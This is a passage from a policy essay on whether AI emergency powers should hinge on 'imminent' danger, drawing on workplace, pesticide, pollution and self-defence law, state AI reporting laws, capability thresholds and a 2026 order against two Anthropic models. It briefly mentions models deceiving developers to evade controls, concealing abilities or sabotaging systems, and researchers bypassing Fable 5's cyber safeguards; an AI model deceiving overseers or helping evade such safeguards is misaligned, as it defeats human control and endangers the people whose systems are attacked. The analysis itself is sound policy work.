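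The second half of this definition ties imminence to the government's response time. If ordinary enforcement would take four months, a corroded boiler that is likely to burst within two months is an imminent danger, even if nobody expects it to burst this week. If the boiler would probably hold for a year, the inspector can rely on a citation. The imminent period is as long as ordinary enforcement takes, and a court order is quicker, so the law doesn't make officials wait until it is too late to act.

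For health hazards, OSHA's *Imminent Danger* also requires a reasonable expectation that a toxic substance is present and that exposure will shorten life or seriously reduce someone's physical or mental abilities. The illness does not have to be immediate. A worker who breathes in asbestos today may fall ill in thirty years, but the exposure is happening now, and nobody can undo it.

OSHA, the agency that enforces the act, still has to persuade a judge. Federal mining law defines imminent danger similarly, but it lets an inspector who finds one order miners out immediately, and the mine's operator can appeal afterwards. Needing a judge's approval could delay an order by several days. If an AI agent were already attacking someone's computers, that delay would probably determine whether the order did any good.

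Both laws allow regulation even when no harm is imminent. OSHA sets limits on noise, lead and asbestos, and fines employers who exceed them, without showing that anyone is about to die. A finding of imminent danger only lets it skip the slow procedure. Under the proposal for AI, by contrast, the government could not restrict a model by any procedure unless harm were imminent.

### Pesticides

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to cancel a pesticide's registration to take it off the American market, and the manufacturer can demand a long hearing first. Farmers can keep spraying during the hearing unless the agency suspends the registration to prevent an "imminent hazard". Under the federal pesticide law, such a hazard exists when continued use "during the time required for cancellation" would be likely to have unreasonable adverse effects on the environment, which includes people.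 The agency decides what is unreasonable by weighing the pesticide's economic and social costs and benefits. Congress therefore combined a time limit with something like Hand's formula.

In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), the D.C. Circuit considered the EPA's refusal to suspend aldrin and dieldrin, two insecticides the agency suspected of causing cancer, during proceedings to cancel them. Judge Leventhal wrote that a hazard was "imminent" if there was a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced during the year or two" that the proceedings would realistically take, and he warned against limiting the term to crises. The agency suspended both chemicals in 1974, relying heavily on tumours in mice, and the same court largely upheld the decision.

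A year or two is much longer than the few minutes or hours the Supreme Court seems to have had in mind in *Hess*, and long enough to cover several generations of AI models.

The agency's emergency order against the weedkiller DCPA in August 2024 shows how this definition can cover hidden harm. Farmers used DCPA on crops such as broccoli and onions. If a pregnant woman absorbed it, it could change her baby's thyroid hormone levels, and such changes are linked to lower intelligence later in life. She would feel nothing, and nobody would notice the effect for years. The agency immediately stopped all use and said it had not taken such an emergency step in almost forty years.

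However, the agency had asked the manufacturer for the crucial thyroid study in 2013 and did not receive it until 2022. The definition of "imminent" was broad enough to cover the harm, but the agency couldn't apply it until the evidence existed. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty whenever only the developer can run the necessary tests.

### Pollution

The main federal law on waste, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) of 1976, lets the government sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". Private citizens can bring similar suits. The word "imminent" describes the endangerment, and courts have had to decide whether the injury must also be close.

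The leading case is *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996). KFC found petroleum in the soil of its Los Angeles property in 1988, and the county ordered it to deal with it. KFC spent $211,000 removing the soil and three years later sued the previous owners, the Meghrigs, to recover the money. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against KFC because the contaminated soil was gone by the time it sued and no longer threatened anyone. Justice O'Connor wrote that the law covers a threat that exists now, "although the impact of the threat may not be felt until later".

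O'Connor also wrote that an endangerment is imminent only if it threatens "to occur immediately", which sounds much stricter. Lower courts have mostly reconciled the two statements by requiring the risk to be close, even if the injury would come later. In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), for example, the First Circuit upheld an order making the company pay for a study of mercury that a factory had released into the Penobscot River in Maine, although nobody had proved that the mercury had injured anyone. The court held that a reasonable prospect of future harm is enough "so long as the threat is near-term and involves potentially serious harm".

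This reading fits a latent harm in an AI model reasonably well. Once training has produced a tendency to break into other computers, the danger already exists, much as it does with a leaking drum that someone has buried, and when anyone gets hurt may be a matter of chance. The reading doesn't fit a forecast about a model that nobody has trained, because the danger doesn't exist yet. A regulator would need evidence about an existing model or, at the least, a training run that had already gone wrong.

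The statute in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case often cited in support of early action, did not use the word "imminent". The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. People also absorbed lead from food, water and paint, so no study could show exactly how much harm the petrol did. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge Wright reasoned that to endanger people is to threaten them, so the agency did not have to prove actual injury. "Awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation," he wrote. He also thought a small risk of great harm could count as much as a large risk of small harm, which is close to Hand's reasoning in *Dennis*.

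The agency was right about lead. Average levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead. But the law in *Ethyl* did not use the word "imminent", so the case can't establish that a distant harm meets that test. It does show that a legislature can let regulators act without it.

The Eighth Circuit used imminence to decide how quickly a polluter had to stop. Reserve Mining was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, and the waste contained fibres that resembled asbestos. A trial judge closed the plant in 1974, and the appeals court let it reopen within days. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the appeals court held that the dumping endangered public health and had to end, but that the company could have a reasonable time to build a disposal site on land because the danger was not imminent. A court could similarly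 give an AI developer several months to fix a serious but slow danger and order an immediate halt only for an urgent one.

### Self-defence

In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British envoy accepted the principle but argued that the raid met it. International lawyers still treat Webster's words as the classic standard for striking before an enemy attacks.

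The *Caroline* standard is about as strict as the incitement test, and for a similar reason. If there is time to deliberate, there may also be time to negotiate, warn or arrest someone. The standard also assumes that the defender can see the attack coming.

US Justice Department lawyers rejected that assumption in a paper on killing American citizens abroad who are senior al-Qaeda leaders. NBC News published the paper in February 2013, after a drone strike killed one such citizen, Anwar al-Awlaki, in Yemen in 2011. The paper's conditions were that a high-level official had found that the person posed an imminent threat of violent attack, that capture was not feasible, and that the strike would comply with the law of war. But the lawyers wrote that an imminent threat did not require "clear evidence that a specific attack" would happen in the immediate future.

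The lawyers had a serious argument. Al-Qaeda planned attacks continually and in secret, and officials might have only one brief opportunity to strike a particular leader. If they waited for the final preparations, they might miss it. The lawyers therefore judged imminence partly by how long the opportunity would last and how much harm might follow if officials let it pass.

However, the paper then let officials presume imminence. If a leader had "recently" been involved in activities that posed a threat of violent attack, and there was no evidence that he had given them up, officials could conclude that the threat was imminent. The lawyers did not define "recently" or "activities". Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that this took away the word's ordinary meaning. He was right, because almost any active leader of the group would meet the condition at any time. The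 imminence requirement therefore hardly limited the strikes, though the other conditions still did. The lawyers also argued that judges should not review these decisions, so nobody outside the executive branch could insist on a narrower reading.

An AI regulator could make a similar last-opportunity argument. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the regulator's last chance to prevent their misuse is the day before publication, and a judge could check that from the release schedule. The argument is much weaker for a model that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can usually switch it off later. But an official who fears blame may see every decision as the last chance, especially if the evidence is secret.

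### The state AI laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a shorter reporting deadline for imminent risks. A developer of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

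New York and Illinois copied the 24-hour rule almost word for word but chose a shorter ordinary deadline. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the deadline runs from when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't postpone it by continuing to investigate.

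| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Deadline for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
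| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

None of the three laws defines "imminent". This matters less than it would in a law that restricted models, because a developer who is unsure can report the danger anyway.

The duty applies only to something that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. All three laws list the same four kinds: unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single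 incident.

Suppose an employee reads the conversation in which the man obtained a method for making toxic gas from a chatbot, and sees that he plans to use the gas tomorrow. The risk of death is imminent, but none of the three laws would require the company to call the police, because nobody has died, the model hasn't deceived its developer, and the developer hasn't lost control of it. The company would presumably call the police anyway.

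The July attack on Hugging Face raises a similar problem, since it injured nobody. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the attack to the European Union's AI Office, although it is unclear how far European law required this. The EU definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the reporting duty as also covering serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

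The EU's voluntary code for AI developers also sets reporting deadlines by the kind of harm rather than by how close it is. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These categories are easier to apply than "imminent", but the longest deadline can apply to an incident that is about to get worse.

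In California, LawAI wants developers to report when a model escapes its controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if no one is hurt. It also recommends that they report near misses and update the state within 24 hours when a risk rises well above the level they last reported. An executive order has already told state officials to propose a broader definition of critical safety incidents. LawAI's suggestions would let the state act on warning signs as well as injuries. Developers would report events they can observe, so they would not have to judge how imminent the next harm is.

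These provisions require reports but don't stop anyone from developing or using a model. Under California's reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, state officials review the reports, may pass them on to other parts of government, and publish an anonymized summary each year. The police can use their ordinary powers if they learn of a crime. A 24-hour notice shortens the government's detection lag, but it doesn't shorten the response time if no official has the power to intervene.

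The version of New York's bill that the legislature passed in 2025 went further. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the harm was not imminent. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes as a condition of signing it, and IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment brought New York closely into line with California. The final act bars large developers from developing or operating a model in New York without a current disclosure statement. But that statement lists the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company that keeps it current can develop a model however dangerous it is.

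*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, defends the emphasis on disclosure, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Reports can inform the next decision, but they only help with a fast-moving danger if someone has already decided what officials may do when a report reveals one.

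### What an AI law could borrow

Suppose a legislature wants to give officials emergency powers over AI models whenever a danger is imminent, and is choosing how to define "imminent". The table applies the broader meanings to a hidden fault in a model that people already use, a dangerous ability that experts expect in next year's model, and a model with a proven dangerous ability whose weights the developer will publish next week.

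| Meaning of "imminent" | Hidden fault | Expected ability | Weights due for publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm could come before ordinary procedures remove the danger (workplaces, pesticides) | Yes, if the fault could cause harm that soon | No, until a model has the ability | Yes, because no later procedure could remove the danger |
| The danger exists now, though injury may come later (pollution) | Yes | No | Probably, since the release is near |
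| This may be the last chance to act (the Justice Department paper) | Only if officials couldn't act later | Possibly, if officials are willing to stretch the word | Yes |

The workplace and pesticide definition is the best candidate, because it is designed to give officials enough time and has worked for harms that nobody could see. But many more dangers count as imminent if the ordinary procedure takes two years than if it takes two months, so an agency could widen its emergency powers by neglecting its hearings. A legislature could prevent that by fixing the period, for example at 90 days. A fixed period wouldn't work for published model weights, though, because they remain dangerous for as long as anyone keeps a copy. For model weights, it would be better to ask whether the *release* is imminent and whether the harm that might follow is serious and reasonably likely.

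The pollution cases would add a useful requirement that the danger already exist in a particular model, which would stop officials from acting on a general fear of AI. But once the injury can be years away, a court has to judge a long-range forecast, as the judges in *Gitlow* and *Dennis* did. Test results would make that forecast better than theirs, especially for cyberattacks, though it would still be harder to check than whether a crowd is about to break into a building. A lawmaker who chose any of the broader definitions would have to accept that difficulty.

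A court that applied the incitement test to a model's answers would use the Supreme Court's meaning of "imminent", whichever definition lawmakers chose. Lawmakers could set their own definition for conduct, such as running an agent that breaks into computers.

OSHA can wait for an imminent danger before it goes to court because it already inspects workplaces, sets exposure limits and requires employers to keep records of injuries. An AI law that copied only the definition of imminent danger would lack the protections that do most to make that definition tolerable in workplace safety. If AI developers had comparable duties to test models and keep logs, officials could reserve emergency orders for rare cases.

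## Other rules for deciding when to act

Lawmakers who want officials to act before harm is imminent have to choose another trigger and decide who must prove that it has been met. The burden of proof often matters more than the wording of the trigger, because evidence about a new model is usually thin and the side that has to supply it tends to lose.

Any of these rules can cause a false alarm (restricting a harmless model) or miss a real danger. The last column of the table shows which error each rule makes more likely.

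| Rule | What triggers action | Who has to prove it | Likelier error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imminence test | Serious harm is likely and close | The government | Missed danger |
| Capability threshold | Tests show that a model has a named dangerous ability | Whoever runs the tests, at present mostly the developer | Missed danger if developers grade themselves, false alarm if officials treat every ability as a danger |
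| Unreasonable risk | The chance of grave harm is too high for the precautions taken | The government, in court | Missed danger if the state can sue only after harm |
| Approval before release | The developer wants to release a model | The developer | False alarm |
| Expiring emergency order | There is good reason to suspect a serious danger | The government, lightly at first and fully within days | False alarm, but a short one |
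| Right to compute | A compelling interest that no narrower measure would serve | The government | Missed danger |

### Capability thresholds

Under a capability threshold, a test result triggers action whether or not anyone plans to misuse the model. AI companies developed the idea in their voluntary safety policies. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds:

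- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.
- A model that people rely on heavily, and that has access to sensitive systems, could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
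- AI takes over AI research, either by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or by doubling the pace of progress.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it about 81 times as effective in that time.

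An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. If they weren't ready, it had to reduce the risk in the meantime. The February 2026 version loosened these rules. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It aims to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Its remaining promises also depend on what competitors do. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that passes the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer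 believes it has a significant lead. The chief executive and one designated officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the decision rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

In November 2026 Anthropic concluded that it had crossed the research threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes the company's filing with the US securities regulator, which bases this conclusion on "what we expect from future models", not what current models have done. An earlier filing had said the company might "imminently" meet the threshold. So the company acted on a forecast, and an imminence rule would forbid officials from doing the same.

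The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "High" model could make existing ways to cause such harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could create new ways to cause it, and OpenAI was to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without having ruled out the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company can therefore release a model that may have reached the highest level if it is satisfied with its own safeguards.

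Thresholds have a clear advantage over imminence, because evaluators can check an ability months before anyone uses it. But thresholds can miss an ability that nobody thought to test, or one that a model conceals. An ability also does not necessarily lead to harm, as the laboratory trial with novices suggests, so a government that halted development whenever a model crossed a threshold would sometimes restrict models that make little difference to criminals.

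If a legislature required companies to publish where their models stand, speech law would again be relevant, since the state would be compelling them to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a California law on disclosing training data. In March 2026 a federal judge let the law stand for now, but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to require facts rather than judgments. A test score is a fact, but a statement that a model's risk is unacceptable looks much more like a judgment.

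### Unreasonable risk

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from weapons, at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes, or other harm that is equally grave. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model while such a risk remained. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

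The standard comes from negligence law, so a court would have asked roughly what Judge Hand asked about the barge. The duty began before training, and the harm did not have to be imminent. However, under a late amendment to the bill's enforcement section, the Attorney General could seek the main fines only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A judge could still have ordered a developer to comply without either.

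Opponents complained that nobody could say what was reasonable in a field without settled standards. Defenders could answer that negligence law has always judged new technologies by what is reasonable, and that the bill told courts to compare a developer's safety plan with those of its peers. The complaint has some merit for the first few cases, when courts would have few other plans to compare.

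The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that open development would suffer. A company that published its weights would have stayed responsible for many versions that other people made from them, so it might have stopped publishing. This is a real drawback, but it arises because nobody can recall published weights. If the original developer isn't responsible for foreseeable misuse, there is often no responsible party with any assets.

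In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only expensive models, when a small specialised one might be just as dangerous. A rule based on tested abilities would meet much of that objection.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote two public letters on the bill and had mixed feelings about it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he illustrates the worry with Anthropic's own policies. When a company writes a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can rewrite its policy within weeks, but statutes are hard to change. This supports a flexible standard, such as reasonable care, more than it supports having no standard.

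### Approval before release

Drug regulators put the burden of proof on the developer. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, kept sending it back because the evidence of safety was inadequate. She didn't know that the drug caused birth defects, so under an imminence rule she would have had to approve it. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to the defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

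The harm from such a system is harder to see, because nobody can name the patients who died while a good drug awaited approval. According to Amodei, a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. An AI model that waited even one year would be obsolete.

Amodei nonetheless wants regulation modelled on aviation. Outside testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei calls for protection against political favouritism but doesn't explain in the essay how it would work. Unlike in drug approval, where a company must prove its product safe, officials would have to find a model unsafe, so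 an uncertain result would probably favour release.

In November 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for federal legislation. One of them would let the government also block training and internal use. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees with this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He expects contested judgment calls and "many huge problems", but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. The AI Futures Project is more enthusiastic about capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could measure that without judging any model's safety, but the cap would slow harmless research too.

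The strictest way to put the burden of proof on developers is to ban development until someone proves it is safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement.

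The proposal treats missing a real danger as so much worse than a false alarm that it would accept an unnecessary ban of any length. Its weak point is the condition for ending the ban. The statement doesn't say how to measure a consensus, and a government that disliked the technology could always find a dissenting scientist to justify keeping the ban. Researchers also can't test a system that nobody may build, so they would have to argue for its safety from evidence about weaker systems. Supporters can reply that engineers certify many dangerous structures by argument before building them, and that if nobody can make a convincing argument that superintelligence is safe, that is a good reason not to build it.

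Amodei and Lifland disagree about when to pause AI development mainly because they have different views of how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, so the AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

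*Radical Optionality*, by the legal scholars Winter and Bullock, criticises precautionary bans on different grounds. It argues that strict rules may push development to countries with less oversight and, more fundamentally, that a principle that starts from ignorance of the risks gives little guidance on what to regulate. Winter and Bullock would spend public money now on expert staff, reporting channels, testing capacity and whistleblower protection, and decide about restrictions later. Their plan would help officials notice dangers sooner, which would support any of the other rules, but it includes no test for when officials should act.

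### Orders that expire

A government can also act quickly on modest evidence if its order expires soon. A federal judge in the United States, for example, can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. Under the imminent danger procedure for workplaces, the limit is five days.

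For AI, an agency with good reason to suspect a serious danger could halt a release for 14 days. To extend the halt, it would have to convince a judge with test results that others could repeat. If the hypothetical three-month delay costs $2 billion, two weeks would cost about $310 million, so officials could accept more mistaken halts. The *Progressive* injunction lasted about six months without any higher court ruling on it. With an automatic deadline, someone would have had to re-examine the evidence much sooner.

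For this to work, the clock should start when the testers get access, because if it started with the order, a developer could use up the time by handing over the model late. The law should also forbid a second order on the same evidence, or an agency could keep renewing a two-week order until it amounted to a ban.

Temporary powers tend to last. In February 2018 the Justice Department used a provision for an "imminent hazard to the public safety" to ban fentanyl-related drugs as a class for two years. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025. The expiry date did not produce the careful review it was supposed to force, though many people think the permanent ban was the right result.

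### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act requires the government to show, before it restricts lawful computing, that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The other rules in this group instead set out what a developer must do before it can go ahead.

Protecting people from a pandemic is surely a compelling interest, so the survival of most safety rules would depend on whether they are narrowly tailored. A state cap on computing power would probably fail, because it would also stop a model that forecasts the weather, and the state could have tested for dangerous abilities instead. A ban on releasing models that had failed a specific weapons test would have a much better chance. In effect, the law pushes regulators away from broad limits on inputs such as computing power and towards capability thresholds, which is a reasonable result.

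Narrow tailoring is hard to apply when the evidence is incomplete, because it requires a state to know which less restrictive measure would be enough, and for a new model nobody may know. Courts that apply strict scrutiny to speech resolve such doubts against the government because of its long record of suppressing opinions. Regulators have no comparable record of suppressing computation, so Montana adopted the same protection without much evidence of the abuse it is meant to prevent.

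### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, and moved more than 100 technical staff from building more powerful models to safety work. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

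No incident prompted Anthropic's delay, according to Amodei's announcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face attack had forced his company's earlier pause in training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An imminence rule would have allowed officials to order something like OpenAI's pause, if they had known in time, but not Anthropic's delay, because there was no model yet and no particular harm in view.

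It is less clear whether Anthropic's delay achieves much. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. In the model, Anthropic's other research, which continues during the pause, matters far more than the date of one training run.

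The same model gives larger effects for a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept this up while AI was automating AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone would delay it by about two months. The model rests on many uncertain assumptions, and the group says the ranges around these figures are wide. Still, the figures suggest that what a delay stops matters more than how many weeks it lasts.

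The delay may do better when judged by its own purpose, because six weeks could be enough to close a security hole, even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. But outsiders can't easily check whether the hole has been closed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

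### The case against trusting officials

All the rules that allow earlier action give someone more discretion, and premise 4 holds that officials would misuse it or make mistakes. Honest mistakes are easier to measure than misuse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 releases are dangerous, and a test catches 18 of them but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It stops 67 models, and 49 of them, nearly three in four, are harmless. Suppose also that an imminence rule would stop only five models, all dangerous.

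Although the test looks like a poor way to regulate, it prevents 13 more disasters than the imminence rule. It also stops 62 more models, which at $2 billion each costs $124 billion, or about $9.5 billion per disaster prevented. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the test justifies its extra cost when the average disaster would kill more than about 950 people. The imminence rule is therefore better for a model that might help with ordinary fraud, but much worse for one that might help start an epidemic. A high rate of official error isn't enough to choose between the rules without an estimate of how bad the missed cases would be.

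Abuse is harder to quantify. *Locked Down*, an essay on the US government's growing security role in AI, describes how officials already influence releases without clear legal authority. They stopped Anthropic from widening access under a programme called Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to hold off releasing its 5.6 models. Companies go along partly because they fear something worse. An executive order has since given the National Security Agency the job of defining which models raise security concerns. Once officials see models before release, they can "slow-roll" the tests, and no judge reviews a delay of a few days.

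The essay also gives the strongest reason to fear early intervention, which is that governments could use the most advanced AI to monitor other developers and the chip supply, and so keep everyone else from catching up. Modern states have usually controlled powerful technologies, and the essay attributes the few failures, such as the attempt to restrict encryption, to technologies that were too hard to contain. AI is easier to control because it depends on expensive, centralised infrastructure and on the government's goodwill. If that is right, giving officials too much power could be as irreversible as publishing dangerous weights. Judge Warren's argument in the hydrogen bomb case, that a court should avoid a mistake nobody can correct, would then count against the government as well.

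There are good objections to a strict imminence rule. It binds officials only when they act through law, and much of the conduct described in *Locked Down* takes place outside it. The rule might even encourage more phone calls. The word "imminent" also gives less protection than it seems to, as the Justice Department's paper on drone strikes showed. And if officials may act only in an emergency, they will make their biggest decisions when they are frightened and few people dare to object. *Locked Down* cites the Patriot Act, passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as late legislation that handed power to the executive. It therefore recommends that Congress pass a modest law soon, and that civilian agencies and independent testers stay involved so that intelligence agencies don't control all the evidence.

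The law could guard against abuse directly by limiting the grounds for blocking a model to a short list of tested dangers, requiring published reasons, and adding the *Freedman* safeguards of a quick decision and prompt review by a court. Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government uses in that action, so that the state can't keep for itself what it denies to others. A determined president with a compliant Congress could still override these safeguards, as they could an imminence rule in an ordinary statute.

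Company executives, like officials, can abuse their power. Without public rules, executives make the decisions, and they profit from releasing models. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether AI companies should police themselves, and points out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his own company was winning it. The objection also applies to the six-week delay in pretraining, since waiting was the company's own choice.

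### Rivals who do not stop

The remaining argument for waiting is that a restriction binds only those who obey it. If a careful developer stops, careless ones will lead development, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic gives this as its reason for dropping its promise to meet its safety standards regardless of what others do. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

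Among American companies, this argument favors a public rule over reliance on voluntary ones. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet do better by racing, whatever the others choose. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of the Axios article. A law that binds them all removes the problem, but an imminence rule would keep that law from applying until very late.

A law can't bind China in the same way. Amodei thinks that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A restriction that delayed American companies by two months would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead, and a two-year delay would use up all of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei as arguing that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States can slow China down in other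 ways, such as controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the slowdown that safety requires, and therefore wants an international agreement first. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the AI Futures Project would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

Foreign competition is a good reason to keep unilateral restrictions short and focused on the most dangerous abilities, but a weak reason to require that harm be imminent. A restriction reduces a country's lead by the same amount whether the harm it prevents is a week or a year away, and a government that must wait until the last week has no time to ask its rivals to adopt the same restriction.

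## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, judged by each test

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer. The government acted because of what users might do with a widely used AI model, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. No court appears to have ruled on the letter or applied any of the tests to it, so any judgment has to rest on the public record.

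### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

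The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

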